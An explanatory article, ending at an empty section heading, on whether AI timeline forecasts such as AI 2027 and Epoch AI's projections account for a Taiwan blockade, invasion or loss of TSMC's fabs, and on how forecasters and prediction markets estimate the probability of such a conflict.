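# How AI timeline forecasts handle a Taiwan conflict and other chip supply disruptions

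## Why does a forecast of AI progress depend on Taiwan?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a probability for each date. Many timelines are based on the growth of compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the specialised chips that provide this power, mostly in Taiwan, which the Chinese government claims as its own and has not ruled out taking by force. Anyone who extends the past growth of compute into the future therefore assumes, explicitly or not, that Taiwan's factories will keep running and exporting chips.

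Forecasters measure the compute used in a single training run by counting arithmetic operations. To measure the world's hardware, they usually convert every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, does this by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. The rate for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses published specifications, and real performance can differ.

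*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute behind the most notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010. For the leading language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Forecasters favor compute because AI's abilities have risen alongside it, and because chips, spending and power supply are far easier to count and project than ability itself. In a report for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extrapolated compute, power and training data to 2030 and judged that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck it found. It then estimated how well AI would perform in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction.

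AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of the research behind a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, shows where Taiwan enters such a calculation. It has the world's AI compute growing 2.25-fold a year for three years, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. That rate is the product of two others: chips get 1.35 times better each year, and factories turn out 1.65 times as many. More chips means more output from TSMC. Better chips depend in good part on TSMC's newer manufacturing processes, so both factors run through the same company. (Compute is not the only input. Better software gets more out of the same hardware, and a halt in chip deliveries would not by itself halt AI progress.)

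### From design to data centre

Nvidia, in California, designs AI chips such as Blackwell. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design rival chips, but according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use. All four companies send their designs to TSMC, which makes the chips.

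TSMC prints the design onto silicon wafers in a fab, or chip factory. The finest patterns require lithography with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines. Each finished wafer yields a batch of processor dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that this step happens about 16 weeks before the complete chip ships.

A processor is of little use without fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips and is the most expensive part of an AI chip. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron make it. Taiwan has almost no presence in this market. Memory's share of the output of Taiwan's chip industry fell from 11.8 per cent in 2014 to 3 per cent in 2025, according to the economic data firm Haver Analytics.

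The memory makers send their stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the processor about eight weeks before the finished product ships, in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. When TSMC runs short of packaging capacity, some of the work goes to ASE, another Taiwanese company, as Zeng (2026) describes for the market research firm IDC.

The packaged chips then go into servers, and the large assemblers are again mostly Taiwanese: Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. But Taiwanese companies don't have to assemble servers in Taiwan, and a server plant is much easier to move than a fab.

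The end of the supply chain is again mostly in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China, counting the chips China makes for itself.

No stage of the chip supply chain has much spare capacity. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that AI company leaders consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the limit on how fast they can add compute. CNAS (2026) quotes an executive at Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips, on TSMC reaching its production limits. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, reported that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, acknowledged in June 2026 that customers wanted more than the company could make. This matters for a forecast of disruption because the AI chip industry currently has too little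 idle capacity to easily make up months of lost production after a stoppage.

### What the percentages count

Writers often treat two common claims about Taiwan as one, that TSMC makes 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips and that nearly all AI chips come from Taiwan. The claims measure different things, but the German broadcaster DW merges them when it says that TSMC makes over 90 per cent of "the most advanced chips used in artificial intelligence".

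TSMC's 90 per cent share is of all leading-edge chips, which are those made with the most advanced processes in volume production. The Global Taiwan Institute (2026), a policy institute in Washington, puts the share above 90 per cent. Epoch AI puts it at about 90 per cent for the generations labelled 3 to 5 nanometres, which current AI chips use. Most of those chips go into phones, computers and other products. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took only about 12 per cent of the world's leading-edge processor dies in 2025.

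That figure is also TSMC's share, not Taiwan's. TSMC has begun production in Arizona, so the two shares could diverge, but they have not yet. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) reports that about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips (chips that process data rather than store it) are still made in Taiwan, and that one of six planned Arizona fabs is operating.

Bloomberg Economics (2026) gives a much lower figure for Taiwan, 62 per cent of cutting-edge logic chips. This is a share of production capacity, based on 2024 data, so it includes other firms' factories whether or not customers want their chips. It also depends on which chips count as cutting-edge. The research firm TrendForce, which drew the line at 7 nanometres, put Taiwan's share at 80 per cent in 2023 and expected it to fall to 66 per cent by 2026 (Taipei Times, 2023). Bloomberg's broader measure may be better for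 a study of the whole economy, but in an AI timeline it would considerably understate the exposure to Taiwan.

Epoch AI says that nearly all of the world's AI chip supply passes through TSMC. The main exception is Huawei, which builds its Ascend chips through a separate Chinese supply chain because American export controls cut it off from TSMC. Huawei accounted for roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. Its share of compute is smaller because its chips are weaker. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

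Two other figures cited in this debate measure different things. TSMC took 69.9 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026), but that total includes cheap chips made on old processes. Chmura, an American economics consultancy, calculates that 94 per cent of graphics processors imported into the United States came from Taiwan as of January 2026, which leaves out any that American factories make for American buyers.

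There is no comparable percentage for packaging because TSMC does not publish its capacity. Epoch AI describes CoWoS packaging as "essentially controlled by TSMC". Trade analysts estimate that TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 at the end of 2025, and that the four big American chip designers used over 90 per cent of it in 2025.

A forecaster who looks only at wafer fabs will underestimate how much AI depends on Taiwan, because TSMC's packaging would be harder to replace than its fabrication. AI already uses almost all advanced packaging capacity, and TSMC holds almost all of it. In leading-edge fabrication, TSMC's competitors hold about a tenth of capacity, and AI chips needed only slightly more than a tenth in 2025. Those competitors could nearly have met AI's need for processor dies by turning away phone makers, leaving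 aside the work of moving a design to another firm's process.

### Installed stock and new supply

Losing Taiwan's output would stop new supply, the AI chips that arrive in a given period. Existing data centres would keep running on the installed stock, which is all the AI chips already in use.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total AI chip sales to date at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The installed stock is always somewhat smaller, because some delivered chips wait in warehouses for power or buildings. New supply has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, based on Epoch AI's finding that quarterly additions double every nine months. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the designer Broadcom delivered Google chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, roughly an eighth of the January total.

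AI compute is growing so fast that, at any given time, most of it was installed recently. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled during 2025, so about two thirds of the year-end total was added that year. Retirements of old chips are very small compared with those additions.

Suppose the stock of compute stands at 100 and would grow 2.5-fold a year without disruption, reaching 250 after one year and 625 after two. If new supply falls to zero and no chips wear out, the stock stays at 100, which is 40 per cent of the expected level after one year and 16 per cent after two. Developers would then have far less compute than they had planned for and forecasters had assumed.

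### Quarantine, blockade, invasion and the loss of fabs

How long the supply of new chips stays down depends on what happens to Taiwan. "A Taiwan conflict" covers at least four events, which would affect chips very differently.

| Event | Do fabs still make chips? | Can chips leave Taiwan? | Can the stoppage be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Yes, as long as fuel and materials arrive | Mostly, on Chinese terms | Yes, within days |
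| Blockade | Until supplies on the island run out | Few or none | Yes, though idle fabs may need months to restart |
| Invasion | Probably not during the fighting | No | Only if fabs, utilities and staff survive |
| Physical loss of fabs | No | Only what was already finished, if transport works | No: someone has to rebuild the capacity |

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, distinguishes a quarantine from a blockade by who leads it. In its report *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, a quarantine is a law-enforcement operation in which China's coast guard imposes customs rules on traffic to Taiwan, the navy stays in the background, and goods continue to flow to those who comply. In the milder of the report's two scenarios, Chinese vessels stop only one or two ships in a week, most shipping companies file the required declarations, and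 Beijing claims success and scales the operation down. This would barely affect the supply of compute, but because the scenarios concern ships bound for Taiwan, a longer quarantine would first affect the fabs through their imports of fuel and materials. CSIS also notes that China could single out particular types of goods, which could include chips.

A blockade is a military operation to cut the island off, possibly with mines and missile strikes. CSIS (2024) distinguishes a blockade meant to force Taiwan to give in without a landing from a short one that prepares the way for a landing. A forecaster who assumes the fabs survive a blockade intact is assuming the first kind. Even that kind may escalate, since Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, has said that Taiwan would treat a blockade as an act of war, according to The Strategist. While it lasted, a blockade would also hold roughly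 four months of unfinished production on the island, because TSMC fabricates a processor some 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before. Bloomberg Economics thinks fabs that had stood idle for lack of inputs could take months to resume exports.

An invasion would stop exports immediately, and probably production too, even if no missile hit a fab. In Bloomberg Economics' scenario, cyberattacks and severed cables cut off the fabs' utilities, and engineers are reluctant to work under siege. Bloomberg Economics also says damage to the fabs "may be unavoidable" because military targets lie close to industrial ones. The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* goes further, calling it likely that in a shooting war one side or the other would destroy much of Taiwan's chipmaking, so that everyone loses access to it.

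An invasion could thus cause the physical loss of the fabs, but the two are separate events for modelling purposes. The fabs could also be lost without any conflict. Haver Analytics notes that the industry's concentration in one place exposes it to natural disasters. If only the wafer fabs were lost, the supply of finished chips would take time to fall, because packaging lines could keep finishing dies already in the pipeline for some weeks.

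Economic studies have less reason to distinguish between these events. For simplicity, Bloomberg Economics assumes that both a war and a blockade last a full year, although it expects a real blockade to end much sooner. In both cases it removes 62 per cent of cutting-edge logic chips. The war reduces world output by 9.6 per cent and the blockade by 5.3 per cent, largely because in a war China also halts its own chip exports, fighting disrupts shipping and trade breaks down. Assuming the same loss of chips is reasonable for estimating first-year losses. But AI timelines run well beyond the first year, and from the second year on, the amount of compute depends on whether the fabs are idle or ruined.

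## Do AI timeline forecasts include a chip supply shock at all?

Most AI timeline forecasts do not include a chip supply shock. The best-known forecasters project compute along a smooth curve. They may flatten the curve to account for shortages of power, packaging or lithography tools, but they don't model a war that closes TSMC's fabs. Some forecasters leave out a Taiwan shock without comment, and others state a condition that excludes it. Some include it in a scenario for AI development without saying how likely that scenario is. Very few include its probability in their calculations, as Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did in 2023 when they estimated the chance that a war derails AI development.

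Forecasts have assumed smooth growth in compute since the first detailed compute-based models. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, projected when developers would have that much, and got a median of 2050. Tom Davidson later added the effect of AI automating its own research and got 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and updated inputs give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Neither model includes a sudden halt in chip production. When the median was thirty years away, a few lost years would have been small compared with the other uncertainties, but they are a much larger share of a forecast that runs only to 2030.

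### Left out without comment

Romeo Dean's April 2025 compute forecast for AI 2027 is the clearest case of a forecast that examines chip supply but leaves out a conflict over Taiwan. Dean found that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would slow chip production before the end of 2027. After that, Dean expected wafer production to become the limit and to cut yearly growth in chip output from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold. Dean noted TSMC's dominance but never mentioned Taiwan, a blockade or a war.

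Dean's forecast accounts for some political influences on who gets chips, including weak enforcement of American export controls and enough smuggling to keep China's share of the world's AI compute at roughly 12 per cent. But Dean did not consider whether Taiwan would keep shipping chips.

The omission matters most for the forecast's final year. Of the 100 million H100-equivalents that Dean projected for the end of 2027, 60 million come from that year's production. If new supply stopped at the start of 2027, the stock would stay near 40 million. The scenario's leading company trains Agent-4 between August and December 2027, when the world has about 80 million. A stoppage in January would therefore halve the global stock that the company draws on. The stoppage would hardly affect the scenario's earlier milestone, the automation of coding in March 2027.

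AI 2027's separate forecast of when AI would automate coding did include a subjective adjustment for geopolitics and the economy. The adjustment could cover a war, but a reader cannot tell how much of it, if any, is for Taiwan.

Later forecasters who built on Dean's work have left the same gap. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, from 2026, starts from the AI 2027 projection but expects slower growth, mainly because ASML can build only a limited number of EUV machines. It projects that growth in compute will fall from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, when the world's AI data centres will draw about 370 gigawatts. The forecasters worry a good deal about Europe's dependence on other countries, and want it to own enough compute that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off its access to AI. But they don't discuss a war over Taiwan, which would cut off new chips for Europe and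 nearly everyone else.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, replaced its forecasting model in December 2025. The new AI Futures Model estimates when a leading company will have an "automated coder", AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff. The group projects effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) and estimates how much of it an automated coder needs. Its projections allow for slower growth as companies reach limits on chip production, investment, hiring and energy. Lower projections of compute and staff together account for about one year of the difference between the new model's dates and the old ones.

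Two authors then adjusted the results by judgement. Eli Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo added a year. Lifland mainly cited possible flaws in the model and shortages of training data, and Kokotajlo cited general caution among other things. Neither gave a war as a reason, and Lifland did not lengthen the tail to account for disasters such as the loss of Taiwan's fabs.

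### Left out under a stated condition

In the summer of 2026 the group wrote in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates now apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It admitted that it had been unclear before. Its supplementary notes had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, but its members had given the matter little thought, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite.

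The new condition probably excludes a Taiwan war, though the wording leaves some doubt. Its only example is government intervention to slow AI down. Such an intervention would keep developers from progressing as fast as they technically could, whereas losing the fabs would lower that maximum speed by leaving them with less hardware. Someone could reasonably read the condition as "no regulation" and think that the forecast still allows for a war.

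The update also introduced a simple method that doesn't include compute. It takes an estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers' work, subtracts one, and assumes that the result keeps growing exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a twofold speed-up today, a doubling time of five months, and a twentyfold speed-up once an automated coder exists. The result must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The five-month doubling time depends on growing supplies of chips, because they helped to produce the past trend, but the formula would give the same date even if deliveries stopped tomorrow.

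The full model takes compute as an input. It now simulates the training run of the leading AI system, partly to estimate the effect of policies that reduce the available compute. The same calculation could be run for a blockade of Taiwan, given a plausible path for compute, but the model doesn't include one.

Epoch AI's projections have a looser condition. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, examines whether fourfold yearly growth in training compute is technically feasible if nobody stops the industry. It considers power, chip manufacturing capacity, data, and the unavoidable delays within a training run.

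*AI in 2030*, Epoch AI's report for Google DeepMind, assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it should not. It projects that the installed capacity of leading AI chips will grow 2.3-fold a year, and that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the training compute of 2025's. Its summary gives the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, supply bottlenecks in chips or energy, and the automation of much AI research. A blockade of Taiwan would count as a supply bottleneck, but a forecaster would have to model it differently from an ordinary one, because it could stop new supply almost entirely rather than just slow its growth.

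Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between the start of a project and its deployment. Current trends would produce a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035, even without any disruption to chip production. A forecaster adding a Taiwan shock has to decide which of these growth curves to subtract it from, because a stoppage would remove less compute if growth was going to slow anyway.

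Epoch AI has also studied how a war can affect the AI supply chain, though not as part of these projections. After the Strait of Hormuz closed during the war in Iran, it traced the effects of the liquefied natural gas shortage on electricity prices in Europe and Asia, and on the fabs and data centres that depend on that electricity.

### Written into a story

War over Taiwan appears more often in scenarios than in models. In AI 2027, China's leaders consider a blockade or an invasion, but only in response to America's lead in compute. The team also runs tabletop exercises in which players take the roles of governments and companies, starting at a point in the scenario when AI is close to automating research. AI 2027 reports that in these games "sometimes Taiwan gets invaded", and that a few escalate to a world war. Most games still end with the development of superintelligence, AI far better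 than the best humans at almost everything.

An invasion has a larger effect in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a forum story that borrows AI 2027's fictional American company, OpenBrain. By late 2026, China has fallen behind because nearly all its compute is in older or smuggled chips. Its leaders had always planned to take Taiwan and now bring the plan forward by a year or two. The United States stays out, partly because a trade dispute has already limited its imports from the island. The invasion mostly succeeds, but TSMC's engineers destroy their factory to keep China from using it. China does not get the compute it invaded for, and AI progress slows.

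The story describes a plausible mechanism that the smooth curves leave out, but it doesn't give the odds of an invasion, so a forecaster can't use it to change a forecast date. A forum simulation, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI*, removes Taiwan's output from AI 2027's compute figures and has the same limitation.

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), also doesn't estimate how an accidental or hostile loss of chips would affect timelines. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments deliberately delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040.

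### The complaint that any war would be about AI

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives the fullest criticism of these omissions. It argues that most AI forecasters, if they consider a conflict with China at all, assume it will be largely about AI. AI 2027 fits that pattern, as does another scenario the post cites, in which China blockades Taiwan only in 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development.

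China has reasons to act that are unrelated to AI. Its leaders talk constantly of Taiwan's "return", and its armed forces are building invasion barges and rehearsing landings with civilian ferries. The author suggests that China's leaders may see the next few years as a chance to act before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country against the United States, and that Xi Jinping, at 72, may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime. In *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a post from 2026, a long war over Iran triggers the conflict by giving China an opportunity.

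China's motive for attacking matters to a forecaster because it affects when the war starts. If China attacks only once AI is clearly about to decide the balance of power, the war comes late, when developers already have most of the compute they need. It might then change who reaches the AI milestone first more than when they reach it. A war that starts for other reasons can come in any year, including while AI is still far from the milestone and each year's new chips matter more. The terms of a settlement could differ too. The post's author thinks an American government not yet convinced of AI's importance might bargain away export controls, or even give China access to TSMC's technology, to end a blockade.

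The author does not object to models that leave out wars, but asks forecasters to say clearly when they do this and to estimate the risk if it is significant. The author would also like separate forecasts of AI progress in the event of a war.

Part of this argument depends on how far away advanced AI is. When many people expected AI to start rapidly improving itself in about 2027, an unrelated war had little time to come first. The author thought the risk had become more relevant as forecasts moved into the 2030s. Kokotajlo objected in the comments that this was misleading about the group's views. The author had relied on Lifland's median settings for the model, which gave an automated coder in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034. The author then changed the post to say that only some of the forecasters had medians in the 2030s. Another commenter doubted that the correction mattered much,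 since Kokotajlo's forecast gave at most a 27 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2028 and Lifland's gave less than 25 per cent. On those figures, a war in 2027 would still probably have come before an automated coder.

The forecasts have since moved earlier. In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The summer update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. This weakens the complaint, but half the probability still falls after the median. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. His forecast therefore implies a one in five chance that an automated coder is at least eight years away, and a war could interrupt the supply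 of chips in that time.

### The case for leaving the shock out

The best defence of leaving out a supply shock is that a conditional forecast is easier to interpret. The summer update describes forecasting the fastest technically feasible progress as more informative than mixing in guesses about slowdowns. If forecasters made a single adjustment for war, regulation and recession, readers couldn't tell whether a later date reflected the forecasters' view of AI or their view of the risk of war, and anyone who disagreed about Taiwan couldn't remove that part of the adjustment.

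With a conditional forecast, readers can add their own view of the risk. Written out for a single kind of shock, the calculation is:

P(AI by a date) = P(no shock) × P(AI by that date, given no shock) + P(shock) × P(AI by that date, given a shock)

Suppose Halstead's 60 per cent for January 2030 is the forecast without a shock. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of losing Taiwan's chips before then, and that the loss would halve the chance of an automated coder by that date. The overall probability is 0.9 × 60 plus 0.1 × 30, or 57 per cent. A three-point correction is smaller than the disagreements among the forecasters themselves, and leaving it out does little harm. With a 30 per cent chance of a shock, the result falls to 51 per cent, which is harder to ignore. (The calculation is crude, because a shock in 2029 would do much less to a 2030 forecast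 than one in 2027.)

This is a good defence of the method, and the post's author accepts most of it, but it works less well for what forecasters have published. The calculation needs a forecast without a shock, the chance of a shock, and the chance of reaching the milestone after one. The AI Futures Project gives only the first. Many readers won't do the calculation and will take "mid-2028" as a prediction of what will happen.

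The complaint still holds in late 2026, in a narrower form. The AI Futures Project now states a condition, but only in general terms, and Europe 2031's forecasters published their forecast the same year without one. A forecast could add a Taiwan conflict to its list of exclusions in one sentence. Estimating the risk is harder, and the AI Futures team has some reason to leave that to others, since they write in the summer update that they "aren't China experts".

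## How likely do forecasters think a blockade or invasion is?

Recent estimates of the chance that China invades Taiwan range from 2 per cent a year or less to about 11 per cent. Most estimates for a blockade are higher. Some of the spread reflects disagreement, but much of it arises because forecasters differed in how they defined an invasion or a blockade and how far ahead they looked. The newest figures date from mid-2026, and none is a forecast about chips.

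### Invasion

Polymarket is a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a contract's price in cents is roughly the percentage chance that traders give the event. On 29 July 2026, a contract on China invading Taiwan by the end of 2027 cost 13 cents, according to *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* on Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket prices. The contract pays out if China begins an offensive to take control of any inhabited territory that Taiwan governs, so an attempt to seize Kinmen, a group of small islands just off the Chinese coast, would count even if the fabs on the main island kept running.

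The price may also be too high because betting against an invasion ties up money. A trader who does so pays 87 cents and waits 17 months to collect a dollar. If the site pays no interest and the trader could earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere, 87 cents is a fair price when the chance of an invasion is about 8 per cent.

Metaculus combines predictions from volunteers, without any betting. Its question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) covers several deadlines, each with its own probability. In mid-November 2025, when 886 people had taken part, the combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance of an invasion before 2028, down from 20 per cent in July. The July forecasts for later deadlines were 30 per cent before 2030 and 41 per cent before 2035.

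Traders on Manifold, a play-money market, put the chance of a full-scale invasion before 2030 at 35 per cent in April 2026 (*Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*). An automated comment there gives the threshold as 1,000 Chinese troops on the main island. The traders were more pessimistic than Metaculus forecasters had been in July 2025, even though the Metaculus forecast covered nine more months. A difference in definitions can't explain this, because the market settles according to the Metaculus question. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* had earlier reported Manifold odds of 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. Its author thought the first figure a bit high and bet accordingly.

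Prediction market prices can also jump for no obvious reason. The Prediction Report's *Will China Invade Taiwan Next Year?* (2025) records that Polymarket's price for an invasion by the end of 2026 reached 44 cents on 24 July 2025, then fell to 17 cents later that year. That July, Metaculus forecasters gave an invasion less than half the probability implied by the peak price, even though their deadline was a year later. A forecaster who copied the market price on the day of the peak would have built an alarmingly high risk of invasion into an AI timeline.

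### Blockade

Forecasts of a blockade rose in 2025 while those of an invasion fell. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a full-scale blockade a 30 per cent chance before 2030 and a 50 per cent chance before 2035. The figures had risen to 40 and 60 per cent by January 2025, and were 40 and 70 per cent in November, according to Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023). Only 90 people had answered, about a tenth as many as had answered the invasion question, so a few newcomers with strong views could have caused part of the rise.

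Polymarket traders, by contrast, lowered their estimates over shorter periods. Benzinga's *Will China Attack Taiwan In 2026?* (2025) reports that their estimate for a blockade by June 2026 fell from 24 per cent on 18 October to 17 per cent in late November and 10 per cent on 30 December, even though China was holding live-fire drills near the island. Under the contract's rules, a blockade begins when the threat or use of force restricts foreign commercial traffic to or from Taiwan's main ports or airports. On 30 May 2026, Orrery's *Will China blockade Taiwan* gave 9 per cent for a blockade by the end of that year. Traders had exchanged only about $540 in the previous day, so that price deserves little weight.

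The lowest estimate comes from a forecasting pool run by the American research organisation RAND. In late November 2025, its members gave a 1 per cent chance that China would invade, blockade or attack the main island within six months, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. At the time, Polymarket traders gave a 17 per cent chance of a blockade alone over a slightly longer period. The six months passed without a blockade, but this is only weak evidence for the lower figure, because a 17 per cent forecast also implies about a five-in-six chance of no blockade.

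The RAND question is the most useful of these for a forecaster interested in chips, because it covers several kinds of attack at once. Separate probabilities for blockade and invasion are hard to combine. China would probably blockade the island during an invasion, so adding the two would count many wars twice. The chance that at least one happens lies between the larger of the two probabilities and their sum.

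None of the questions covers how long exports would stop. A blockade that China lifted after ten days could make a contract pay out the full dollar but barely delay AI. The chance of losing Taiwan's chips for a year or more is therefore lower than the chance of a blockade, possibly much lower.

### What specialists expect

In a late 2023 survey for CSIS by Lin, Hart and colleagues, American and Taiwanese experts also thought a quarantine or blockade was more likely than an invasion over the following five years.

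Surveys with longer deadlines produce much higher headline figures. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks strategists and foresight experts every year whether China will try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. In the 2023 edition, *Welcome to 2033*, 70 per cent agreed that it would, but only 12 per cent agreed strongly. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* reports that the share who agreed fell to 50 per cent in the next year's survey and rose to 65 per cent in the one after. The newest edition, *Welcome to 2036* (2026), draws on answers from autumn 2025. TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036* reports that the share was back at 70 per cent, among nearly 450 respondents.

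These figures are shares of people, not probabilities. If every respondent's estimate of the chance of an attack rose from 45 to 55 per cent, the share agreeing with the statement could go from none to all. So the fall to 50 per cent and the return to 70 need not mean that anyone's estimate of the risk changed much.

The Council on Foreign Relations asked experts about a shorter period, and they gave a cross-strait crisis at least a 50 per cent chance of occurring in 2026. But a crisis can fall well short of a war, and the ratings are not much use as probabilities because the experts rated 28 of the 30 scenarios on their list at 50 per cent or higher.

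Experts and forecasters already differed before the recent figures. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts published between 2013 and 2023. Many experts expected China to use some kind of force within ten years, though not necessarily to invade, while forecasters rated the overall risk of war as low.

### The 2027 date and the summits

Much of the concern about the next few years comes from American officials' long-held belief that Xi Jinping told China's armed forces to be ready by 2027, their centenary, to take Taiwan by force if needed. The date is a deadline for readiness, not for an attack. Liu (2026) argues in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that talk of a countdown to 2027 has led many observers to overstate the likelihood of war.

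American officials now partly agree. They consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). This is partly because Xi's anti-corruption campaign has slowed military preparations and because Beijing wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election brings in a friendlier government. If the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins again, the officials think the danger will rise, and one of them expects 2028 to be tense.

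The purges have left the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, with only two active members, including Xi. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence institute, considers an attack unlikely while the commission is in that state. But it also raises the possibility that Xi removed the top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang thought an immediate attack infeasible and preferred a 2035 deadline. By contrast, *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, concludes that an invasion is likely within one to three years. It finds that waiting would weaken China's position on 11 of 13 factors in Xi's decision.

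Donald Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and the two met again in Washington in September and in China in November. There is little sign that the May summit changed forecasts much. Orrery's *The market moved* showed Polymarket's price for an invasion by the end of 2027 at 17 cents just after the summit, compared with 13 cents in late July. If the monthly risk had stayed the same, the shorter time remaining would have lowered the price to 15 cents, which is about half of the fall.

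Both prices predate the later summits. The officials who spoke to Reuters a week after the September meeting cited the state of China's army and Taiwan's politics as reasons for their view, not anything the two leaders had agreed. Trump said only that Taiwan had come up and that Xi understood the American position. Since the May trip, Trump had held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, calling it a "negotiating chip". Withholding it could please Beijing now but make Taiwan easier to attack later.

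### From a deadline to a yearly risk

A 10 per cent chance by 2028 and a 35 per cent chance by 2030 are hard to compare directly. It helps to convert each into a yearly risk, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. For a probability P over n years, and a risk that stays the same each year, the formula is:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 14 per cent chance of war over five years means a yearly risk of about 3 per cent, since the chance of peace is 0.86 and the fifth root of 0.86 is about 0.97. If the yearly risk stays constant, the chance of war is 26 per cent over ten years (1 − 0.86²) and 36 per cent over fifteen (1 − 0.86³). These figures are less than double and triple 14 per cent because the risk in each later period applies only if war has not already started.

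| Source | Date | Event | Deadline | Probability | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Nov 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island | Within six months | 1% | 2% |
| casens (Metaculus) | Nov 2025 | Full-scale invasion | Before 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Orrery (Polymarket) | Jul 2026 | Offensive to take any inhabited territory | End of 2027 | 13% | 9% |
| Manifold | Apr 2026 | Full-scale invasion | Before 2030 | 35% | 11% |
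| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | Full-scale blockade | Before 2030 | 40% | 12% |
| Orrery (Polymarket) | May 2026 | Blockade | End of 2026 | 9% | 15% |

For an invasion of the main island, 3 to 5 per cent a year seems more reasonable than the 9 to 11 per cent that the two markets imply. Polymarket's figure includes attacks on outlying islands and is probably inflated for the financial reason given above, and Manifold's traders risk only play money. But 11 per cent is not absurd, and the choice between these estimates depends on which forecasters one trusts.

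### Is the risk the same every year?

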